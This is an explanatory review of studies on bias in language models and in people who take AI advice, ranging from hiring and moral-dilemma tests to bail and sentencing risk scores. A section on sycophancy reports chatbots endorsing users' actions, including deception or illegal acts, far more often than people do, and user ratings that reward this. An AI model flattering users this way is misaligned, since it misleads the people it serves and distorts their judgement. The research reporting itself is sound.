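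Human participants and language models decided how much to lend to the owner of a small firm and how much to donate to a nonprofit's founder. They also rated a boss and judged how much they would trust a babysitter. Both favoured people who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. The human participants tended to form one overall impression, while the models weighed each quality more separately.

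The models also responded to age, religion and sometimes gender when every other detail was identical, especially in decisions about money. Older people often got better terms, but sometimes got worse ones. Dover said AI's biases "can be more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger" than those of humans. That supports the claim that some models amplify human bias in some decisions, but not that language models do so in general. The models' decisions often differed, and some models rewarded a trait that others penalised.

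A consistent bias can do more harm than its average size suggests. In a town where half the lenders offer older applicants $100 more than younger ones and the other half offer them $100 less, there is no age bias on average, and a disappointed applicant can go to another lender. If all the lenders then adopt one model that offers older applicants $50 more, the bias is smaller than any single lender's was, but younger applicants can no longer avoid it by going elsewhere.

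### Stereotypes about invented groups

Paired tests check for biases that a model already has. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models form new ones. In a hiring game, a model repeatedly assigned members of four invented groups to jobs and learned whether each hire succeeded. In the main version, every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, so there was no real difference between the groups.

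The models nevertheless sorted the groups into different jobs. Suppose a model first hires a doctor from group A, who succeeds, as nine in ten candidates would. That success favors choosing the next doctor from group A, who will probably succeed too. The model may never get evidence that doctors from group B would have done just as well.

Wu and colleagues measured this with an index that rises as the groups become more segregated by job. People playing the game scored 0.84 and the models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 1.83. Newer and larger models generally segregated the groups more, even though they do better on standard bias tests, which ask isolated questions. The researchers suggest that more capable models draw firmer conclusions from early results and so explore less.

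This habit did not help the models find the best candidates. In another version, each group really was best at one kind of job, with success rates ranging from 90% for the best group to 75% for the worst. After 40 rounds of hiring, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Telling the models to be fair helped only a little, but adding diversity to the goal they had to maximise reduced segregation below the human level in almost all of them. In a version about resettling refugees, most models also relied less on ethnic group when they knew each person's age and education. The effect might therefore be weaker in recruitment, where a model sees a whole CV and may never learn how well the new employee did. It is a more serious concern for AI agents that keep a record of past decisions and learn from the results.

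The game is good evidence that models can stereotype more than people do under the same conditions. It does not show that models exaggerate existing prejudices, because the researchers had invented the groups and nobody was already prejudiced about them.

### Why the tests disagree

In the recruitment simulation that Bano and Zowghi describe, two models favoured men for software engineering jobs, whereas Rozado's 20 models together favoured women. Both results can be correct, because software engineering is a stereotypically male job and an average over many kinds of decision can hide a preference for men in one of them.

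The format of the question also affects the result. Rozado describes an earlier study in which models preferred CVs with female names when they compared two candidates, but rated men and women almost equally when they saw one CV at a time. A model can give equally good candidates the same rating, but it has to choose one in a direct comparison, so a slight preference can decide the outcome.

Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas about people with different protected characteristics, in 50,400 trials. They found biases in every model, but which groups benefited depended on the model and on whether the dilemma involved protecting or harming people. Openly released models favoured marginalised groups more strongly than closed models did.

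Some of the disagreement may come from how a file reveals the person's group. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and others, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Developers may have trained models not to penalise a stated race or gender without removing the models' response to subtler signs. Label swapping cannot detect that response, because each text appears equally often under both labels and any effect of its style cancels out. Rozado also used files written by language models. As Rozado acknowledges, real men and women may describe their achievements differently, and a model might respond to that.

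A model's preference for women in these tests amplifies human bias only if human decision-makers also favour women, but less strongly. If they favour men, the model has reversed the bias. Rozado's results are therefore evidence against the idea that language models simply exaggerate traditional prejudices, although they do not show that the models are fair.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Psychologists have also tested models for cognitive biases. Comparing models with people is often easier in these tests because both can answer the same questions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for a preference for inaction (omission bias) and a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded.

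404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with a dilemma in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be either whether you would leave the call to help or whether you would stay on it instead.

| Question | Answer from someone who prefers inaction | Answer from someone who always answers "no" |
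|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | No (stay) | No (stay) |
| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Yes (stay) | No (leave) |

The two biases produce the same answer with the first wording, so asking only that question could not separate them. Suppose a model advises helping in 20% of runs with the first wording and in 60% with the second. On average it advises helping 40% of the time, a mild preference for staying. The 40-point difference between the wordings is the yes–no bias.

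*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments, the first of which gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the moral dilemmas, which included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. The models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. In the cooperation problems, such as saving water during a drought, the models were more altruistic than people.

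Omission bias and the preference for "no" both appeared again in an experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in one with everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". People's answers changed somewhat with the wording, but the models' changed far more. The models amplified omission bias, which is common in people, but their preference for "no" did not amplify a human bias, because the human participants had no such preference.

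The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause of the biases. The version that had only learned to predict text showed neither bias, and neither did one that researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version its developer had trained as a chatbot showed both. For that model family, this is strong evidence that the biases came from the chatbot training and not from human writing on the internet. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers, a common way to train chatbots, is not enough to detect such inconsistencies. He also said that the team had not tested whether the advice changes anyone's judgement.

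### Retests on newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) followed up these experiments with 20 dilemmas, ten newer models and 1.35 million trials. Some of the effects were very large. For example, with extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no".

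Such a gap could arise because the model avoids the word "yes", favours whichever option comes last, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these possible causes by reversing the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. For Sonnet 4.5, the word accounted for 70 points of the gap and the order for 21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed.

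GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, with a gap of 8 points that could be due to chance. But with neutral labels, it leaned 42 points towards agreeing, whether the question asked if it approved of an action or opposed it. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar tendency. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at length, but several clear ones with reasoning switched off.

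Language models therefore do not always have the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025, but every newer model tested had at least one measurable bias of this kind. Huang did not test people, so it is unclear from these figures whether the newest models are still more sensitive to wording than people are.

Readiness to act also differs greatly between models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of 1,000 requests to each of two OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did so 99.2% of the time. When saving the group meant pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never advised pushing him, but o1-mini did 40.1% of the time. In both dilemmas "yes" meant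 acting, so part of the difference could be that o1-mini is more inclined to answer "yes".

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that merely relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

Larger models do better on some tests and worse on others. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Bias was lower in larger models and with more specific prompts. In the hiring game, however, larger models formed stronger stereotypes, so a company cannot assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make its decisions fairer.

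### From a laboratory prompt to a product

A company that builds a recruitment product on a language model adds its own instructions, chooses which details the model sees and decides how to use the answer. It might remove names, score applicants one at a time or pass a shortlist to a recruiter. Any of these choices could reduce or increase a bias that researchers found with a simple prompt. A test of ChatGPT reveals little about the tools of a supplier such as Workday unless they use the same model in a similar way.

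The candidates in a test may also be more evenly matched than real ones. A slight preference for one gender would rarely change the outcome if one applicant were much better qualified, but it could decide many cases near a cut-off score. The overall effect depends on how many applicants score close to the cut-off, which varies by employer.

Models also change faster than researchers publish. Huang's test of moral dilemmas included the newest models in these studies, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Rozado's test of gender and ethnicity used older models such as GPT-4.1, so its 56.4% result may not apply to a product that runs on a newer model.

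An employer could avoid much of this uncertainty by running a paired test on the product itself. It would take real applications, swap the names and other signs of gender, and run both versions through the product the way its recruiters do. If recruiters also judged some of these applications without seeing the product's output, the employer would learn whether the product was more biased than its staff.

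## Experiments on people who receive biased AI advice

A paired test shows whether a model is biased, but not whether its bias changes what people decide. To test that, researchers randomly choose which participants receive biased advice. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in age, skill and prejudice, so a large difference in their decisions must come from the advice. Neither the before-and-after comparison in Broward County nor Amsterdam's pilot could rule out other causes in this way.

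Researchers can't ethically let biased AI advice influence decisions about real defendants or benefit claimants, so they use invented cases. They mostly recruit students or paid online participants, and often make the advice wrong on purpose.

### Sad faces and happy faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments on 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but they answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

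The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it then answered "more sad" for 65% of 300 new sets. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias, so the exaggeration came from learning people's answers.

Then 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and 300 with the network. For each of those 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, that rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer on that set, so the participants had learned its bias rather than just copied its answers.

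Practice had removed the new participants' slight initial bias, so they had no overall bias when they began interacting with the network. The network therefore gave them a bias instead of amplifying their own. The amplification occurred across the sequence from the first group to the network to the second group, with biases of 3 points, 15 points and, by the end, 11 points respectively.

### Why the network exaggerated

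When a model trained to match people's choices can't distinguish two cases, it matches the most choices by always giving the more common answer, as in the earlier example of recruiters who slightly preferred men. Some sets of faces are easy to distinguish, so the network exaggerates people's bias only on the rest. The figures below, for 100 sets, are invented but reproduce the experiment's results.

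| Sets of faces | Sets people call "more sad" | Sets the network calls "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 35 clearly sad | 28 (80%) | 35 |
| 35 clearly happy | 7 (20%) | 0 |
| 30 borderline | 18 (60%) | 30 |
| Total | 53 | 65 |

This network's answers match people's 74 times in 100 (28 + 28 + 18), compared with about 63 for a network that picked answers at random in the same proportions as people.

If this explanation is right, noisier labels should produce more exaggeration. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on two more sets of labels with the same 3-point bias, one otherwise correct and the other random.

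| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network reproduced the bias exactly when the labels were clean. When the labels were random, it classified every set of faces as sad, because the faces contained no information about the label and "sad" was more likely to be correct.

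Inconsistent human decisions are therefore risky training data even when their average bias is small. If caseworkers often disagree about similar files, a model can learn little from the files and is more likely to rely on any general tendency in the caseworkers' decisions. This may have contributed to the wider gap in Amsterdam's model, whose labels were officials' partly subjective judgements, but the published figures can't confirm it.

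### Human advisers and false labels

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the network. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged ten sets of faces each. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not clearly different from the first group's rate. When other participants received these people's answers as advice, their own judgements hardly changed.

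That could be because the human advice was less biased or because people listen less to other people. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave one group the network's answers labeled as a person's and another group human answers labeled as an AI's.

| Source of the advice | What participants believed | Changed their answer when the adviser disagreed | Rise in their own "more sad" answers |
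|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

When people disagreed with another person's answer, they changed their own 31.8% of the time if the answer was labelled as AI and 11.3% of the time if it was not. The actual source of the answers affected the bias people learned more than the label did. Glickman and Sharot point out that a trained network is more consistent than a person, which makes its bias easier to learn.

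The label effect probably depends on the task. People may have assumed that software is better at averaging 12 faces in half a second, in which case following it was sensible. They might defer less to an AI's judgment of whether a defendant felt remorse.

### Moving dots and financial managers

In another experiment, 120 people estimated on each trial what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, and later saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, one was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made large random errors.

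After working with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6. They took on only a small part of its bias in 30 trials, but in a follow-up with five blocks of trials, the average bias reached 5 points and was still growing. The accurate algorithm cut the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to the starting point, the two algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking staff whether a system affects their judgement is therefore a poor check.

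The last main experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants were shown six people, each from a different race and gender group, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group saw abstract patterns instead of the generated images, and their choices showed no clear change.

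Here people did start with a bias, at least compared with the 17% expected from random choice, and the images increased it. However, they were guessing who has a job, which is different from deciding who should get it, and some may have treated the images as information about real financial managers.

### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested what happens when people stop receiving advice from a biased AI. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. The simulated AI was right about 50 of 60 samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants could tell the correct answer by looking at the sample, and those without the AI rarely made mistakes.

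In an online experiment with 199 people, participants assisted by an AI misjudged 35% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 6% for unassisted participants. When the assisted participants later worked without the AI, they still misjudged 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the unassisted group. They also tended to apply the AI's mistake to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen it judge.

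A further experiment with 197 people tested whether practising alone first would protect them. The table gives error rates on the samples where the AI was wrong.

| Order | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had just judged these samples almost perfectly did as badly as the others once they had the AI's advice. About 81% of participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so many must have followed its advice despite knowing it could be wrong.

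Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the lasting errors. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on advice, or they may have learned a wrong rule from it. The mistakes on evenly mixed samples support the second explanation, because inattention alone would not make people err in the same direction as the AI.

Participants varied widely around these averages. In the first of these online experiments, the error rate averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so some participants must have followed the bad advice nearly every time while others hardly ever did. An employer could find staff who nearly always follow bad advice by occasionally giving everyone cases with known answers and wrong advice.

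### Stereotypes strengthened and reversed

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested amplification directly by measuring social bias in the same people before and during advice. In four experiments, 782 people chose words to describe the characters of strangers in photos. Earlier participants had rated how strongly each word was associated with men or women. Everyone first judged 24 faces alone, and on average they already chose more stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women.

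They then judged 24 new faces with advice. In the first two experiments, the supposed AI highlighted two of the six words offered. For some participants, it always chose words that fitted the stereotype, which made their choices more stereotyped than before. For others, it recommended typically male traits for women and typically female traits for men, and their original bias reversed.

In the second experiment, participants took on 46% of the bias in stereotyped advice but only 29% of the bias in advice that contradicted stereotypes. They resisted the contradicting advice mainly when it gave men typically female traits. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigns have challenged stereotypes of women but done little about those of men.

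In the other two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions around words the researchers had chosen. These descriptions also strengthened or reversed stereotypes, and the model's explanations made advice that contradicted a stereotype more persuasive.

A participant who reverses a stereotype by calling every woman assertive and every man gentle is no fairer, because they still judge by gender as much as before. The task also made advice easy to accept, since a photo can't show whether a stranger is gentle and wrong answers harmed nobody.

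### Forgetting how rare a disease is

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and a scan detects 8 of them but gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result (8 of 107) have cancer, yet many people, including doctors, guess far higher.

von Felten and colleagues studied this bias in their experiment with 46 people and fictitious patients. Participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever, having read that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. They worked with two AI models. One had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly from dengue cases, as might happen if a developer collected data during an outbreak.

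The balanced model's advice lowered people's odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about 21%, while the skewed model's advice raised them by about 58%. Even before they saw the advice on a new patient, people also became more likely to suspect dengue with the skewed model and less likely to with the balanced one.

People partly recognised the skewed model's bias. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. A biased adviser can evidently do two kinds of harm at once, since people rejected much of this model's good advice and still drifted towards the diagnosis it was skewed to favour.

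The results on base-rate neglect are tentative. The sample was small, and the researchers changed their analysis after registering their plan, so they call this part exploratory. Their claim that people did not initially neglect dengue's rarity is also questionable. Participants had just read that dengue was very rare, yet before receiving advice they made about 63 dengue diagnoses for every 100 colds.

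### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Advice can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In the invented example below, two investigators each examine 100 guilty and 100 innocent people.

| | Cautious investigator | Lenient investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people identified | 60 | 80 |
| Innocent people accused | 20 | 40 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |

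Both investigators are equally accurate, but the second needs less evidence to accuse someone and so accuses twice as many innocent people. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing such decisions, measures the two qualities separately. If *H* is the share of guilty people identified, *F* is the share of innocent people accused, and *Z* converts a share into its position on a normal curve, then

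sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Both investigators have a sensitivity of about 1.1. The first has a threshold of about +0.3 and the second about −0.3.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and a control group had no help.

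Overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. But recommendations lowered people's thresholds by about 0.2 compared with the control group, and by 0.34 when the AI also explained its advice. The tools without a recommendation caused no clear change, although people took about 49 seconds per decision with them, compared with 29 seconds for plain recommendations. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were more accurate, but their thresholds did not differ from those of other participants.

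The lower threshold may have corrected some excess caution, since unassisted participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. In a fraud investigation, however, the same change would lead to more false accusations, and an agency that monitored only overall accuracy would not notice the increase.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

In the experiments so far, software pulled people away from their own judgement, but a chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 11 leading models by Cheng and others, published in *Science* in 2026. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. For example, if people approved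 of 40 in 100 such actions, the models would approve of about 60.

One version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), includes a live experiment on conflicts between people. Participants who used a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than those who used a less agreeable one, and they were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' personality, background and attitude to AI.

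People who used the sycophantic chatbot also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on such ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that misled users, and could make the problem worse.

This gives people prone to confirmation bias a new source of supporting evidence. A manager who already suspects an employee of theft might describe the case to a chatbot, receive agreement, and count it as a second opinion. The study did not test such decisions, and people may be more careful when deciding about someone else's job than when judging their own quarrels. But requiring a person to review the AI's output would offer little protection here, since the reviewer already agrees with it.

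### How far the laboratory results reach

Random assignment makes these experiments strong evidence that biased advice can cause biased decisions. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens at work, mainly because the researchers chose how biased to make the advice. An adviser that is wrong about every sample of one kind, or that recommends only stereotyped traits, may be far more biased than the software an employer buys. To estimate the harm from a real product, researchers would need to audit its bias and measure how closely its users follow its advice.

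The experiments could overstate or understate how much biased advice affects real decisions. Participants had little reason to resist bad advice, because the patients were invented and no real decision depended on the answers. Professionals have training and may have to answer for their mistakes, which could make them more careful. But they also face harder cases, time pressure and sometimes punishment for departing from the software's prediction, as the documents in the UnitedHealth case describe. Studies of professionals making real decisions are needed to tell which of these influences matter more.

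Online volunteers are not a representative sample of the public either. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect might be larger or smaller in other people. This is somewhat less of a concern because Vicente and Matute found the same pattern in students and online volunteers, and Allan and colleagues repeated their result with a second recruitment company and an older, mostly White sample.

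The short timescale of these experiments is a bigger limitation. Most lasted about an hour or less, and participants were tested without the AI almost immediately afterward. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long the learned bias lasts. It might fade within a day, or grow in someone who uses the same system every working day for years.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with the same tissue samples. Their first experiment had 175 students. They told some that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The next two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows participants' error rates on the kind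 of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | About 30% | About 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | About 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

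In every experiment, participants warned of the risk made fewer errors on average than unwarned participants. The third experiment is the most informative because it included people who never had the AI. While the AI was on, warned participants made eight times as many of these errors as people working alone, and only slightly fewer than unwarned participants.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in this experiment still reduced the bias people carried over after the AI was switched off. They base this on the finding that the unwarned group then did clearly worse than the unassisted group, while the warned group did not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the warned and unwarned groups did not clearly differ from each other. The second experiment gives better evidence that a warning can help.

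The first experiment has a similar problem. The paper recommends stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, and the averages support this, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. A company loses little by trying the advice.

Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong is not enough to keep people from following its bad advice. Students who were not told the error rate estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice most often. They seem not to have checked each case for mistakes.

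Warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and others in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. In Vicente and Matute's own first experiment, however, the messages did not make people do worse on the samples where the AI was right.

### Explaining an AI's bias

A more ambitious remedy is to show users how biased an AI is, and against whom, during each decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested this with 48 Americans who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers altered real criminal records so that Black and White candidates, and men and women, had identical histories and reoffending rates. They made the AI's recommendations equally favourable to each group and right half the time. Participants then saw a chart of the AI's supposed bias, based on randomly generated figures.

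The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between each participant's accuracy for one group and for the other, regardless of which was higher. The average gap between Black and White candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points without the AI to 11.1 with the AI and the chart. They conclude that the explanations made people fairer.

The unequal number of decisions in each condition undermines this conclusion. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the AI and the chart. Someone who judges only four Black and four White candidates will often judge one group more accurately by chance, and any such difference, in either direction, counts as bias on this measure. People were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. The last column shows the average gap that unbiased people with that accuracy would produce by chance.

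| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | About 27 points |
| With the AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | About 19 points |
| With the AI and the chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | About 14 points |

Chance can account for the whole improvement. The researchers say they ran a simulation beforehand to check that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but the figures they report closely follow the pattern chance would produce. Fairness explanations may still work, especially if they contain true information about a real model. A better test would give each participant the same number of decisions in every condition.

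Participants' average usability score for the system fell from 73 out of 100 with plain AI advice to 65 with the chart. They agreed with the AI about as often in both cases.

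## Field studies of professionals who use AI advice

Judges, caseworkers and doctors, unlike the volunteers in most laboratory experiments, often have information about a case that the software lacks. Most of the evidence on whether a tool makes their decisions more or less biased comes from American courts, which record both the tool's scores and the judges' decisions.

### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer describes the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail. The officer could also report a risk level, which came from a checklist that state officials had based on a statistical model of past cases. Defendants could score up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A score of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

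In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which covered about 90% of cases. A judge could overrule the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation under a new law, with high-risk cases, which did not. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. But the rise was 17.5 points for White defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received similar bail at these risk levels.

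The scores explain only part of the resulting gap. Black defendants had higher risk scores on average (6.4 points against 5.3), so fewer of them qualified for the recommendation. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail, but the actual difference was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the unequal response came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to respond less to the recommendation, regardless of a defendant's race. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

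One possible reason is that Kentucky's judges are elected. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the law recommended release, but Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed areas may have felt less protected by this excuse. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. It leaves the racial comparison out of its main text, so the figures on race come from the earlier version.

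Kentucky's overall release rate also rose by only 4 percentage points after its reform, compared with 37 points if judges had followed the tool, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by 2016.

### How a neutral score can widen a racial gap

In the invented example below, a score recommends release for 80% of defendants of each race in each of two counties, one rural and one in a city. Before the score was introduced, judges in both counties released 40% of all defendants. The rural judge now follows every recommendation, while the city judge ignores the score and still releases 40%.

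| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| In the rural county | 80 | 30 |
| In the city | 20 | 70 |
| Released before the score | 40 | 40 |
| Released if both judges followed the score | 80 | 80 |
| Released when only the rural judge follows it | 72 | 52 |

The racial gap grows from zero to 20 points, although the score is neutral and neither judge treats Black and White defendants differently. Black defendants as a group are still better off than before, as they were in Kentucky.

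A single judge who overrules recommendations selectively can have a similar effect. If one judge handled all 200 defendants and accepted 90% of the release recommendations for White defendants but 75% for Black defendants, 72 White and 60 Black defendants would be released. Training judges to treat defendants equally might help here, but it would not reduce the gap between the two counties.

### Sentencing in Virginia

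In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep those at low risk out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the low-risk cut-off with people just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, except that those below the cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. The recommendation made them 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and shortened their sentences by about 23%.

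Judges still gave alternative sentences to fewer than half of the people recommended for one. Asked about the scores, one Virginia judge said, "I also don't go to psychics".

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Among the judges who responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to White defendants'. Part of this increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part came from harsher treatment of Black defendants than of White defendants with the same score.

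In Kentucky, the racial gap grew because some judges responded too little to the tool's recommendations, but in Virginia it grew among the judges who responded most. Making judges follow a tool more closely therefore narrows a racial gap only if the tool's recommendations are more equal than the judges' decisions would otherwise be.

Strict compliance with the tool's recommendations could lead to harsher punishment of young defendants. They get high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally been lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 percentage points.

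The tool did not clearly reduce reoffending or the overall use of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, concludes that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their tools by law, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead agreed to a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex, to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court.

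From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives counts for the first 1,891 people. The following shares of people who received a signature bond are calculated from those counts.

| | Without the score | With the score |
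|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White people | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white people | 72.7% | 73.7% |

The gap between women and men grew from about 5 points to 12, while the gap between White and non-White people shrank from about 4 points to 1. With samples of this size, both changes could be due to chance. Imai and colleagues treat the wider gender gap as suggestive and conclude that the score had no substantial effect on racial differences.

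### Counting mistakes nobody can see

A bail judge can err by releasing someone who commits a crime or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved. Court records don't show the second kind of mistake. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how researchers can still use a randomised trial to find out whether an AI tool reduces the total number of mistakes.

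Random assignment gives each group about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group than in the other, he or she must have wrongly demanded cash from fewer of them in that group. The share itself is unknown, but it cancels out when the groups are compared.

Imai and colleagues' counts illustrate the calculation.

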